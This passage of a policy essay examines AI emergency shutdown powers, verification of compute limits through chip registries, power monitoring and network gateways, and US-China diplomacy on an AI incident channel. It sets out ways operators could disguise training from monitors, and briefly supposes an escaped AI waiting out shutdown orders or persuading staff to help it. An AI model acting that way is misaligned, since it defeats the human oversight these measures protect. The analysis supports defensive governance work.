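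### False alarms and misuse

When real incidents are rare, most alarms can be false even if the warning system is accurate. Suppose a real incident happens once in ten years, and a warning system detects 99% of real incidents but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. It will produce between three and four false alarms a decade, so only about one alarm in five will be real. If officials add an independent check that recognises 95% of real incidents and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, about 84% of confirmed alarms will be real, and an unjustified shutdown will happen roughly once in 55 years.

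The extra check takes time, so officials should be able to take minor, reversible steps without it, such as isolating one server on a single alarm. Cutting off a national network would do great harm if the alarm were false, so it should require confirmation from people who use different data and do not answer to the same agency. Excessive caution can also do harm. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and correctly linked it to the evaluation, but did not stop the run.

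Some safety features make false alarms more likely. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect if anyone tampers with them, which would let a criminal or hostile state cause a blackout by tampering. He also suggests operators might need standing orders to shut down if they can't reach the officials in charge. An ordinary communications failure could then set off a shutdown, unless the orders also required evidence of an AI incident.

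Political misuse is a more familiar danger. The Egyptian government cut off the internet to obstruct protesters, and another government could do the same while claiming to fight a rogue AI. A law could make this harder by limiting the first shutdown orders to AI data centres and leaving telephones and ordinary internet access alone. It could require a court to approve any wider order, or to review it within a day or two if there was no time to ask first. It could also require the government to publish its evidence once the danger had passed.

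Countries might also misuse a joint agreement, for instance by reporting a false incident to get a rival's data centres closed during a race to train a new model. Members could require technical experts from several countries to examine the evidence, and could make any country that knowingly raised a false alarm pay for the damage.

Emergency orders could also expire automatically, perhaps after three days, unless a legislature or court renewed them. But an AI system that knew the deadline could stay inactive until the order lapsed. Three days without activity would therefore not show that the system was gone, so the legislature or court would need to ask whether investigators had found and removed its copies.

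## Whether compliance can be verified

Governments that agree to limit AI training, or to keep a working shutdown switch at every power station, will want to check that their partners are complying. The IAEA has a useful definition of success for nuclear inspections, which is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, early enough for other countries to respond. It aims to detect the loss of fresh plutonium within one month.

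An AI agreement would need its own quantities and deadlines. At full speed, 1,000 H100 chips would reach the training ceiling in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 12 days, and 10,000 would reach it in just over a day. Monthly visits could miss both runs, so inspectors would need instruments that stay on site or records that the operator can't alter. Inspectors would also have to avoid exposing military secrets or giving a rival the weights of a valuable model.

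In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They therefore argue that verification and enforcement should make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years. They add that weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination.

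Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that:

- the operator describes its declared work accurately
- the declared work follows the rules
- declared data centres do no undeclared work
- no undeclared data centres exist

A cheating state needs only one gap in a verification scheme, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. MIRI's treaty would cover even clusters of little more than 16 chips, which would be much harder to verify.

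### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which could in principle perform all four tasks by itself. Three are technical and three rely on people.

**On-chip security features** would make AI chips record the computations they run. One such feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. No other layer offers such detailed evidence. But a state might exploit a flaw in the chip, extract the secret key that signs the certificates, or get a supplier to build in a hidden weakness. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

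Many chips already have some version of these features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones would withstand a determined state. Engineers still need to develop open, thoroughly tested designs, and chipmakers need to adopt them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise concludes that the protected processing areas on AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them.

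**Network taps** copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. A state could evade the taps by encrypting the traffic or using connections they don't cover. The links between neighbouring chips are the hardest to reach because manufacturers build them into proprietary hardware, so the most thorough taps would require new designs. Researchers also lack a complete method for showing from traffic alone that a cluster ran only what its operator declared.

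**Analog sensors** measure physical effects such as power use and heat. Inspectors would re-run random pieces of the declared work on separate, secured computers, then check whether the results match and whether the sensors recorded more power use than the work required. A state could fake the results or keep its hidden work within the margin of error. Operators could fit sensors to existing data centres, but this would require manufacturing them, protecting them against tampering and finding better ways to predict a job's power use.

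**Whistleblower programmes** give employees a safe way to report violations, such as regular private meetings with inspectors. **Interviews** may reveal violations that staff are trying to hide, because large groups find it hard to lie consistently. **National intelligence agencies** can uncover cheating without the other government's consent by recruiting informants or intercepting messages, but other countries may struggle to check what an agency reports.

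Governments could start using these three layers with little preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A state could share the secret with only a few loyal people and watch them closely. That is difficult in large projects. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know what a developer is doing. The remaining work is mainly organisational, such as protecting whistleblowers from their own government and agreeing on what inspectors may ask.

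Baker and colleagues regard the six layers of verification as largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be less than 2%. But a government that monitors its citizens closely could weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so the true chance of missing a violation may be considerably higher.

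### Tracking chips and limiting connections

Scher and Thiergart found that most technical methods for verifying compliance were years from being ready. They were still optimistic about verification, because inspectors with physical access to a data centre can often do without those methods.

One proposal would begin with a registry in which owners record every AI chip and its location, and update the record after each sale. Setting this up is estimated to take less than a year, though finding the millions of chips already in use would be difficult. Inspectors would count a random sample of chips in each data centre and use cameras to check that none were removed. New chips would be easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

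A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second can be at most 300 kilometres from the server. However, a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart expected secure versions to take at least two years.

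A faster option might be to enclose an existing chip and a small security processor together in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Development would take an estimated one to two years, and production and installation another year. The processor could also compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work its operator declared.

Their most promising idea for preventing large training runs is to limit the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to everything else. Answering questions requires little outside traffic, since a group that writes 100,000 word fragments a second might send less than half a megabyte of text per second. But groups that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, one full exchange over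 a link of one megabyte per second would take nearly 12 days. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would have to leave a wide margin.

### Tests in 2026

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether power readings can reveal hidden training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip, a successor to the H100. They recorded the power it drew while running 17 language models, in training and in ordinary use, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software identified the type of work from five seconds of readings with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. Training is recognisable mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's weights.

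The researchers then disguised training in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had no examples of the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth, which mixed small weight updates with ordinary use of the model, only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised that rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

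*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. It compares a chip's supply current with recordings made during permitted work and flags anything that looks different. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

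The monitor's weakness is the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording could stop the monitor from detecting another disguise, in which training and ordinary use share the chip. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the monitor with well-disguised training.

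Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson trained only a very small model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre. Thousands of chips training together alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A meter that took two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid most runs when the meter had only five minutes of data, but with a full day of data it caught 87% of them. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result. A fourfold increase is far below MIRI's hundredfold standard, so the meter is useful mainly because operators who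 disguise their training risk being caught.

Measuring how much computation a chip has done is harder than recognising training. A chip can use the same energy for a few calculations or many, depending partly on how precisely it stores numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much work this could hide on Nvidia's older A100 chips. If inspectors had only a power meter, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity. Stricter conditions, such as letting inspectors re-run the declared work in the same operating state, lowered the maximum that could be hidden to about 6%.

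Network checks are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would carry all of a data centre's outside traffic and give inspectors only hashes, short codes that do not reveal the data. Inspectors could later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, where any alteration would produce a different hash. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The gateway has not been built, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

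### Inspecting a declared data centre

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips and its operator says that it only runs a finished chatbot. Inspectors want to know whether it is also training a prohibited model.

| Evidence | What it adds | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and random chip counts | Whether the declared chips are there | Chips that nobody registered, and the work that any chip is doing |
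| Power meter for the whole site | The rhythm of a large training run | A small or well-disguised run |
| Probes on individual chips | Work unlike the approved recording | Training that the operator slipped into the recording |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the declaration is accurate and how much power the work needs | Work that the operator never declared |
| Network gateway | A record of everything that enters or leaves | A model that stays inside the building |
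| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans, hidden rooms and tampering | A secret known to very few people |

Inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If the operator had removed 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that was missing.

If the A100 results applied here, the site could hide a run on the equivalent of 4,100 chips when monitored only by a power meter, and that run could reach MIRI's ceiling in about three days. Under the strictest conditions, the hidden run would have the equivalent of 590 chips and need about 20 days, which would give inspectors much longer to receive a tip from an employee or notice a suspicious power pattern.

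If every chip's monitor raised false alarms as often as Kimpson's did, the site would produce about 27,000 a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of chips raised one together, since a large training run uses many chips at once. But a harmless software update might also trigger alarms on hundreds of chips. An alarm would show only that the work differed from the declaration, so inspectors would have to ask the operator for an explanation and perhaps re-run the work before accusing anyone.

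The gateway would make it hard to remove a prohibited model from the site, but this protects more against theft than against loss of control. Even if its weights never left the building, a dangerous model could cause harm through its permitted connection to customers or persuade staff to help it.

### Sites that nobody declares

An undeclared data centre would have no meters, gateway or inspectors, so other governments would have to find it from the outside or through people who knew about it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes finding such sites as the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

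Analysts can usually find a site of 10,000 H100 chips in satellite images, because it needs large and distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if it deliberately concealed it. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips might remain untraced. The chips already smuggled into China would be among the hardest to add to a registry.

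Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The chips would also run day and night, while most businesses use less power when they close. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had such steady use. In a similar search, a Canadian utility compared the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by over 80%.

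An operator could hide the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Parshall estimates that finding such networks in the United States would in many scenarios take about as many inspections as the country's workplace safety agency carries out each year, roughly 30,000. His estimate excludes sites that generate their own electricity.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a cluster of 100 chips. The two studies differ partly in how much access to data they assume. A government with detailed records from its own utilities could probably find many small sites. A foreign government would have to trust those records or get permission to collect its own data, and the host government might be the one hiding the chips.

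### Verifying resilience measures

Research on verification concentrates on AI development and the hardware it uses. Baker and colleagues cover rules on models, data and code, while Scher and Thiergart cover chip locations, training runs and tests of models. Koopmanschap and Barten survey eight proposals, but only for agreements enforced through computing hardware. None of the three examines how a country could show its partners that its power stations have manual disconnects or that its robots stop without a permit.

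The comparison below is an original analysis and does not come from these works.

| Measure | What an inspector could see | How fast a country could reverse compliance | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical power disconnect | The switch, its wiring and a live test | Hours or days, by wiring around it | Site layouts and weak points in the grid |
| Robot authorization firmware | Whether sampled robots stop when their permits expire | Minutes by software update, or much longer if the check is in fixed hardware | Robot designs and security flaws |
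| Incident reporting | The office, its records and its response to a drill | Immediately, by not sending a report | Details of incidents and of developers' models |
| Compute limits | Chips, power use, traffic and samples of work | Immediately, by starting a prohibited run | Model weights, training methods and customers' data |

A disconnect is the easiest of these to verify. An inspector can watch the equipment lose power when staff open the disconnect, without examining any software. The inspector would also have to look for a second power line or a hidden generator, and check that no computer command can close the switch again. Tests at a power station would be expensive because the plant would have to stop supplying customers, so inspectors might do them during planned maintenance. Seals and cameras could reveal later changes to the wiring.

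Compliance is harder to verify for robots because a test can't rule out a hidden second key. Every robot in a sample of 300 might stop when its permit expired, yet accept a secret command to start again. Inspectors would need to examine the firmware and check that each robot runs the version they examined. AI chips pose the same trust problem on a larger scale. A government might also refuse to let foreigners test its military robots, which could be among the most dangerous for an AI system to capture.

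Incident reporting is easy to rehearse, but compliance is hard to verify in practice. A surprise drill can show that an office answers the telephone at night and that its staff know whom to call, but it is weak evidence that the government would report a real and embarrassing incident. Whistleblowers could help expose unreported incidents, as could companies in other countries that notice suspicious traffic.

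The incentive to cheat also varies by measure. A government that secretly trains a prohibited model may gain a military or economic advantage, whereas one that neglects its disconnects mainly saves money and leaves its own people less safe. Partners could therefore accept weaker evidence of compliance for disconnects than for compute limits. For robot permits, the incentive falls in between, because a country might earn money or gain military flexibility by ignoring them.

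Evidence that a partner has installed its disconnects would also make other governments more confident about paying for their own, which matters greatly for weakest-link measures. A successful test would not show that an official would be willing to use the switch. Joint exercises might provide some evidence of that willingness, particularly if the official on duty had to decide without knowing the scenario in advance.

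Some arrangements for verifying or enforcing limits on AI would also help if a system escaped. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every AI chip is in a monitored facility, the operator can cut power to all the chips in a building from a single point. They present this as a last resort for enforcing limits, but it would also help to contain the escaped system. A registry of chips would give emergency officials a list of places where the system might be running.

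### The secrecy objection

According to Chatham House, China could not agree to checks that let outsiders see its developers' model weights or how they train their models. American companies have similar secrets to protect, so the same objection would probably apply to the United States. It is a strong argument against letting inspectors read developers' files, but several of the methods described above would not require that.

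Chip counts, connection limits and power meters don't reveal model weights, and the proposed gateway would give inspectors only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues would also split the optical signal to the inspectors so that the operator received an identical copy and could confirm that no other information was leaving.

Re-running declared work is more sensitive because someone has to load the model and its data onto other computers. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a jointly guarded facility. Inspectors would control the computers, the developer would control everything leaving the building, and the only output would be a short result such as "compliant". No inspector would see the weights, though the developer would still have to trust that the building had no hidden transmitter. Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets approved software process data without revealing it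 to the chip's owner, could offer similar protection. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, but a hostile state might be able to defeat current versions.

Measuring instruments can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that earlier researchers had used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, so a probe that takes ten million readings a second might be useful to a spy. Taking fewer readings could reduce this risk. In their own results, cutting the number to 1/256 of the original barely affected the probe's ability to recognise training. A meter for the whole site could take a few readings a second and would presumably reveal much less.

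Secrecy does make hidden work harder to detect. In the A100 tests, far more of it could go undetected with a power meter alone than under the strictest conditions, partly because those conditions included re-running the declared work. Chatham House's objection is therefore most serious for an agreement with low compute limits, which a small hidden share of a large data centre could violate. It matters much less for verifying disconnects, drills and chip counts, which requires no access to a model.

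Governments could test the more intrusive methods before risking any secrets. Two rival countries could each train a model that is already public, let the other's experts try to detect the training, and reward anyone who managed to cheat. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend running pilot projects and then trying to defeat the equipment before it is mass-produced.

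## Whether rival governments will agree

Meters and inspectors are useful only where governments allow them, and the consent of the United States and China matters most. Their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, but have published very little about how either would work.

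### The Washington summit

The channel began as a proposal on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to China's Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That probably made agreement easier, since neither side had to give up anything it was competing over.

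President Trump played down the prospects of an agreement. On the day of his main talks with President Xi, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). After the summit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American wording below comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

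| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both leaders agreed to use | "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue | An SI Dialogue on risks and benefits | An AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

China's foreign ministry said that it respected Trump's use of the term "super intelligence" (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)), but Xinhua did not adopt it. The difference looks cosmetic, because the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. It could still cause trouble if an official took the term literally, because an "SI incident" in the sense used in MIRI's treaty would exclude every AI incident so far.

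Senior officials also described the purpose differently. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan adds that Washington has asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). His remark sounds like a complaint about export controls as much as a comment on safety.

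The May summit had followed the same pattern. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of it and finds that they meant different things by "strategic stability", which she calls "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity lets both leaders claim success, but it's a poor basis for a warning system, in which a duty officer has to decide quickly whether an event counts.

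### What the channel still lacks

Neither the fact sheet nor Xinhua's list is a signed agreement, and neither includes penalties or a procedure for disputes. The only planned document in Xinhua's list is a separate memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication, which they agreed to conclude "as soon as possible".

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert, or what each side would tell the other. The American proposal referred to national security, which leaves a lot of discretion to the government that has the incident. The US government could reasonably have kept quiet about the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, because the main companies were both American.

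Xinhua's list doesn't name the offices that will staff the channel. Bessent and He deal mainly with trade and finance, and neither office is an obvious place to receive a technical warning at night. The list also doesn't cover drills, languages or how soon someone must reply. Nuclear notification rules at least require a round-the-clock contact point.

A communication line between rival governments also has to keep working when relations are bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of US arms sales to Taiwan. An incident channel run by technical staff might be less exposed to such disputes, but only if both governments decide beforehand to keep it open during them.

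### Shenzhen and the December G20

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent set out more ambitious aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But on the same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio described only technical-level conversations, with nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

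The United States then tightened its chip controls with the rule on remote access to American chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, but the meeting went ahead. Afterwards Trump told NBC that "it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders' approaches as contrasting.

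In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention guardrails, the incident channel or a session of the dialogue, although one was due that month. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore Trump's description of a conversation, not a commitment by China.

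Bessent was more specific the next day. He first said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second probably would not. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). President Biden and Xi set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

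Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to settle tariff cuts and decide whether a trade truce continues. Rubio thought AI would come up there too, but the United States, as host, has already asked the G20 to leave AI alone. A modest but useful result would be for each government to name the office that will respond on the channel.

### Waiting for a crisis

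Chatham House argued in March 2026 that neither the United States nor China has enough incentive to accept serious limits, and that rapid progress may come only after a crisis. Much of what followed fits that view. Trump sees restrictions as a threat to the American lead, while a limit agreed now could leave China permanently behind. Even the company leaders who called for slower development in September committed to little.

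Chatham House cites Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis to support the second half of its argument. Governments could adopt the conventions on warning and assistance so soon after Chernobyl partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on both in 1984 and 1985, following the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rules on preventing accidents took until 1994, when states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties.

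The response to the financial crisis followed a similar course. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and G20 leaders held their first summit two months later. In April 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board from an existing forum that finance officials had run since 1999. Regulators agreed on stricter rules for banks' capital in 2010 and gave banks most of the decade to comply.

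The Chernobyl accident and the financial crisis gave governments the political will to agree, though most of the content of their agreements came from existing institutions. Both crises were also recoverable. Soviet workers put out the fire and enclosed the reactor, and the plant's other reactors ran for years afterwards. Central banks could lend money until markets worked again. Governments had time to hold inquiries and write rules because people had regained control.

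Waiting for a crisis before acting works only if the first crisis is recoverable, because nobody could use what they learned from an irrecoverable loss of control. Suppose that one serious AI crisis in five would be irrecoverable. If governments act after the first, they have a 20% chance of having waited too long. The chance rises to 36% if they need two crises to convince them, and to 49% if they need three.

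Disaster doesn't reliably bring rivals together. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the United States and China spent much of 2020 blaming each other. The WHO's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and by then the United States had announced that it was leaving the organisation. An AI disaster could easily divide rival governments too, particularly if one suspected the other of causing it.

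A near miss may be enough to prompt agreement, and it is much safer to learn from than a disaster. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended without a nuclear war, and Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline the following June. The dates make it doubtful that the July 2026 incident played the same role for AI. On 21 July, just as OpenAI was disclosing its part in the break-in, the press was already reporting a planned US-China dialogue, according to Asia Times, and Bessent had spoken in May of discussing guardrails. The two governments seem to have started talking without a disaster to prompt them. That counts against the strictest version of the crisis thesis, but they have agreed on too little so far for it to count against the milder version.

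If the IAEA's guidelines made the 1986 conventions possible, governments could draft equivalent guidelines for AI now, including shutdown powers and rules for restarting networks. The drafts might go unused for years, but they might eventually save months of negotiation.

### Agreement without trust

One reason for optimism is that both governments would lose if either lost control of an AI system. A system that had permanently escaped human control would threaten the Communist Party's rule as much as American power. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, though it wrote this soon after the friendly summit in May.

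Shlomit Wagman, who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued in September 2026 that a pact on AI can work without trust. The general idea is familiar from arms control. Each side keeps its promises because it would lose more than it gained by breaking them, and each can check on the other.

A simple model of the incident channel shows how far this can go. Suppose that in each round of reporting, each government's honest report is worth 5 to the other and costs the sender 1 in embarrassment. Both come out 4 ahead. A government that stays silent saves 1, but if the other finds out, the exchange ends for good. Let *d* be the chance that there will be another round and *q* the chance that the silence comes to light. Honesty pays when

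*d* > 1 / (1 + 4*q*).

If silence is always discovered, a government needs only a 20% chance of another round to prefer honesty. The required chance rises to 33% if silence is discovered half the time, and to 71% if it is discovered one time in ten. The governments don't have to think well of each other, but each needs ways to discover what the other has hidden.

The model also shows that fear of losing future exchanges can't influence a government that expects none, such as one whose country's laboratory is about to lose control of an AI permanently. That government would badly need foreign help, however, and might report the problem for that reason alone. The more dangerous case is probably an official who thinks the problem is still small enough to fix quietly.

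Self-interest gives governments less reason to keep to limits on AI development. A government that hides a training run hopes to gain a lasting advantage, and if it succeeds, it may not care that other governments stop cooperating. A pact between governments that don't trust each other therefore looks realistic for warnings, drills and disconnections, but a limit on training would depend on verification good enough to catch a violation before the violator gained that advantage.

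### The Montreal Protocol

Even if Washington and Beijing agree, weakest-link measures need many other countries to take part. The best-known example of such broad participation is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and the parties have ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals the treaty covers.

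The United States, the leading power, had an unusually strong reason to support the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, so nobody had to give up refrigeration.

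Poorer countries had less reason to join, and the protocol used three devices to attract them:

- **Trade restrictions.** Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, then stopped selling to them, and also banned imports of products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. A non-member that could show that it met the limits anyway could be exempted.
- **Extra time.** Developing countries that used little could wait ten years before making the cuts.
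- **Money.** In 1990 the members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching. It started with $160 million for three years, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Scott Barrett, whose work on global public goods helps to classify the AI measures, emphasizes the trade restrictions. They stopped factories from moving to non-members to escape the rules, and they made staying out more expensive with each country that joined. As a result, countries that had all been tempted to wait now wanted to join.

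The AI equivalent would be a club whose members sold advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and large-scale cloud services only to countries that met a common standard. The standard might require a working contact point, a legal power to isolate data centres, and manual disconnects at large power stations. A fund would pay the extra cost of these measures in poorer countries, which would have several years to adopt them.

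Denying chips and cloud services to countries outside the club would put less pressure on them to join if they had another supplier. Suppose that meeting the club's standard would do a country 3 units of harm, and losing all access to chips and cloud services would do it 10. If every supplier belongs to the club, the country is better off joining. But if China stays out and can replace three-quarters of what the country loses, refusing does only 2.5 units of harm, and the country is better off refusing. At present China could not do this for many customers, because Huawei makes so much less compute than Nvidia, but that may change.

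The same devices would do little to bring in China itself. The United States already refuses to sell China the most advanced chips, so it can't threaten to withhold them. It could offer to relax the controls in return for safety measures, but that would give up part of the lead Washington wants to keep. The offer may also be losing its appeal. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy with a licence, while it builds up its own industry.

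The protocol's rule for taking effect would need changing too. It required at least 11 countries to join, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals. The United States has acquired about 72% of recent AI compute and China about 10%, so if the rule were based on compute, the United States would meet the two-thirds condition alone. China's membership would be necessary only if the threshold were above 90%, and it would be simpler to name both countries in the agreement.

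The largest difference between the Montreal Protocol and an agreement on AI is whether countries have substitutes for what they give up. The Montreal model suits resilience measures fairly well, because a power station with a manual disconnect still produces electricity. But a country that gives up training frontier models has no equally good replacement, and a fund would have to be enormous to compensate it for the loss.

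The Montreal Protocol also shows that a country can violate a treaty without its government admitting it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. Air-monitoring stations could detect the emissions without China's permission, but there is no equivalent way to monitor AI development.

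### Peer review and blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's rules against money laundering, achieves wide compliance without a treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989. It has about 40 members, including the United States and China, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 recommendations, most of them through regional bodies.

Experts from other countries visit each jurisdiction and rate separately whether it has the right laws and whether those laws work, for example whether prosecutors secure convictions for money laundering. A jurisdiction with serious failings usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF can place it on a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with a plan of what to fix. The "black list" is for the worst cases, and the FATF asks its members to take measures against them. North Korea, Iran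 and Myanmar have been on it in recent years.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. It works because foreign banks treat customers from a listed country as riskier, and either check them more closely or drop them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that it reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Pakistan spent four years on the list and had to complete 34 tasks before it came off in 2022.

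For AI, national institutes could send experts to test whether a government can receive a warning at night and isolate a server within hours, and to watch staff open the disconnect at a power station. The separate rating for results would be especially useful, because an emergency law does little if no official is prepared to use it. Countries that failed would go on a public list. Chip makers, cloud companies and insurers would need a reason to treat listed countries differently, which members could provide by requiring extra checks on large chip sales to those countries.

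One weakness of the FATF is that it spares powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF did not put the country on a list. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but it has not put Russia on the black list, though Ukraine asked it to. A similar body for AI would probably be too lenient with the countries that matter most.

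The international system against money laundering is slow. Years pass between reviews, and AI capabilities would change several times between one review and the next. By a common UN estimate, governments also seize less than 1% of the money that criminals launder. A financial system can function despite that, but if one unprotected robot factory is enough to make a loss of control over AI irrecoverable, a system that misses most violations offers little protection.

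### Chip makers and data-centre hosts

Outside the two powers, a few places have influence far beyond their size because the AI supply chain runs through them.

| Place | Why it matters | What might bring it in |
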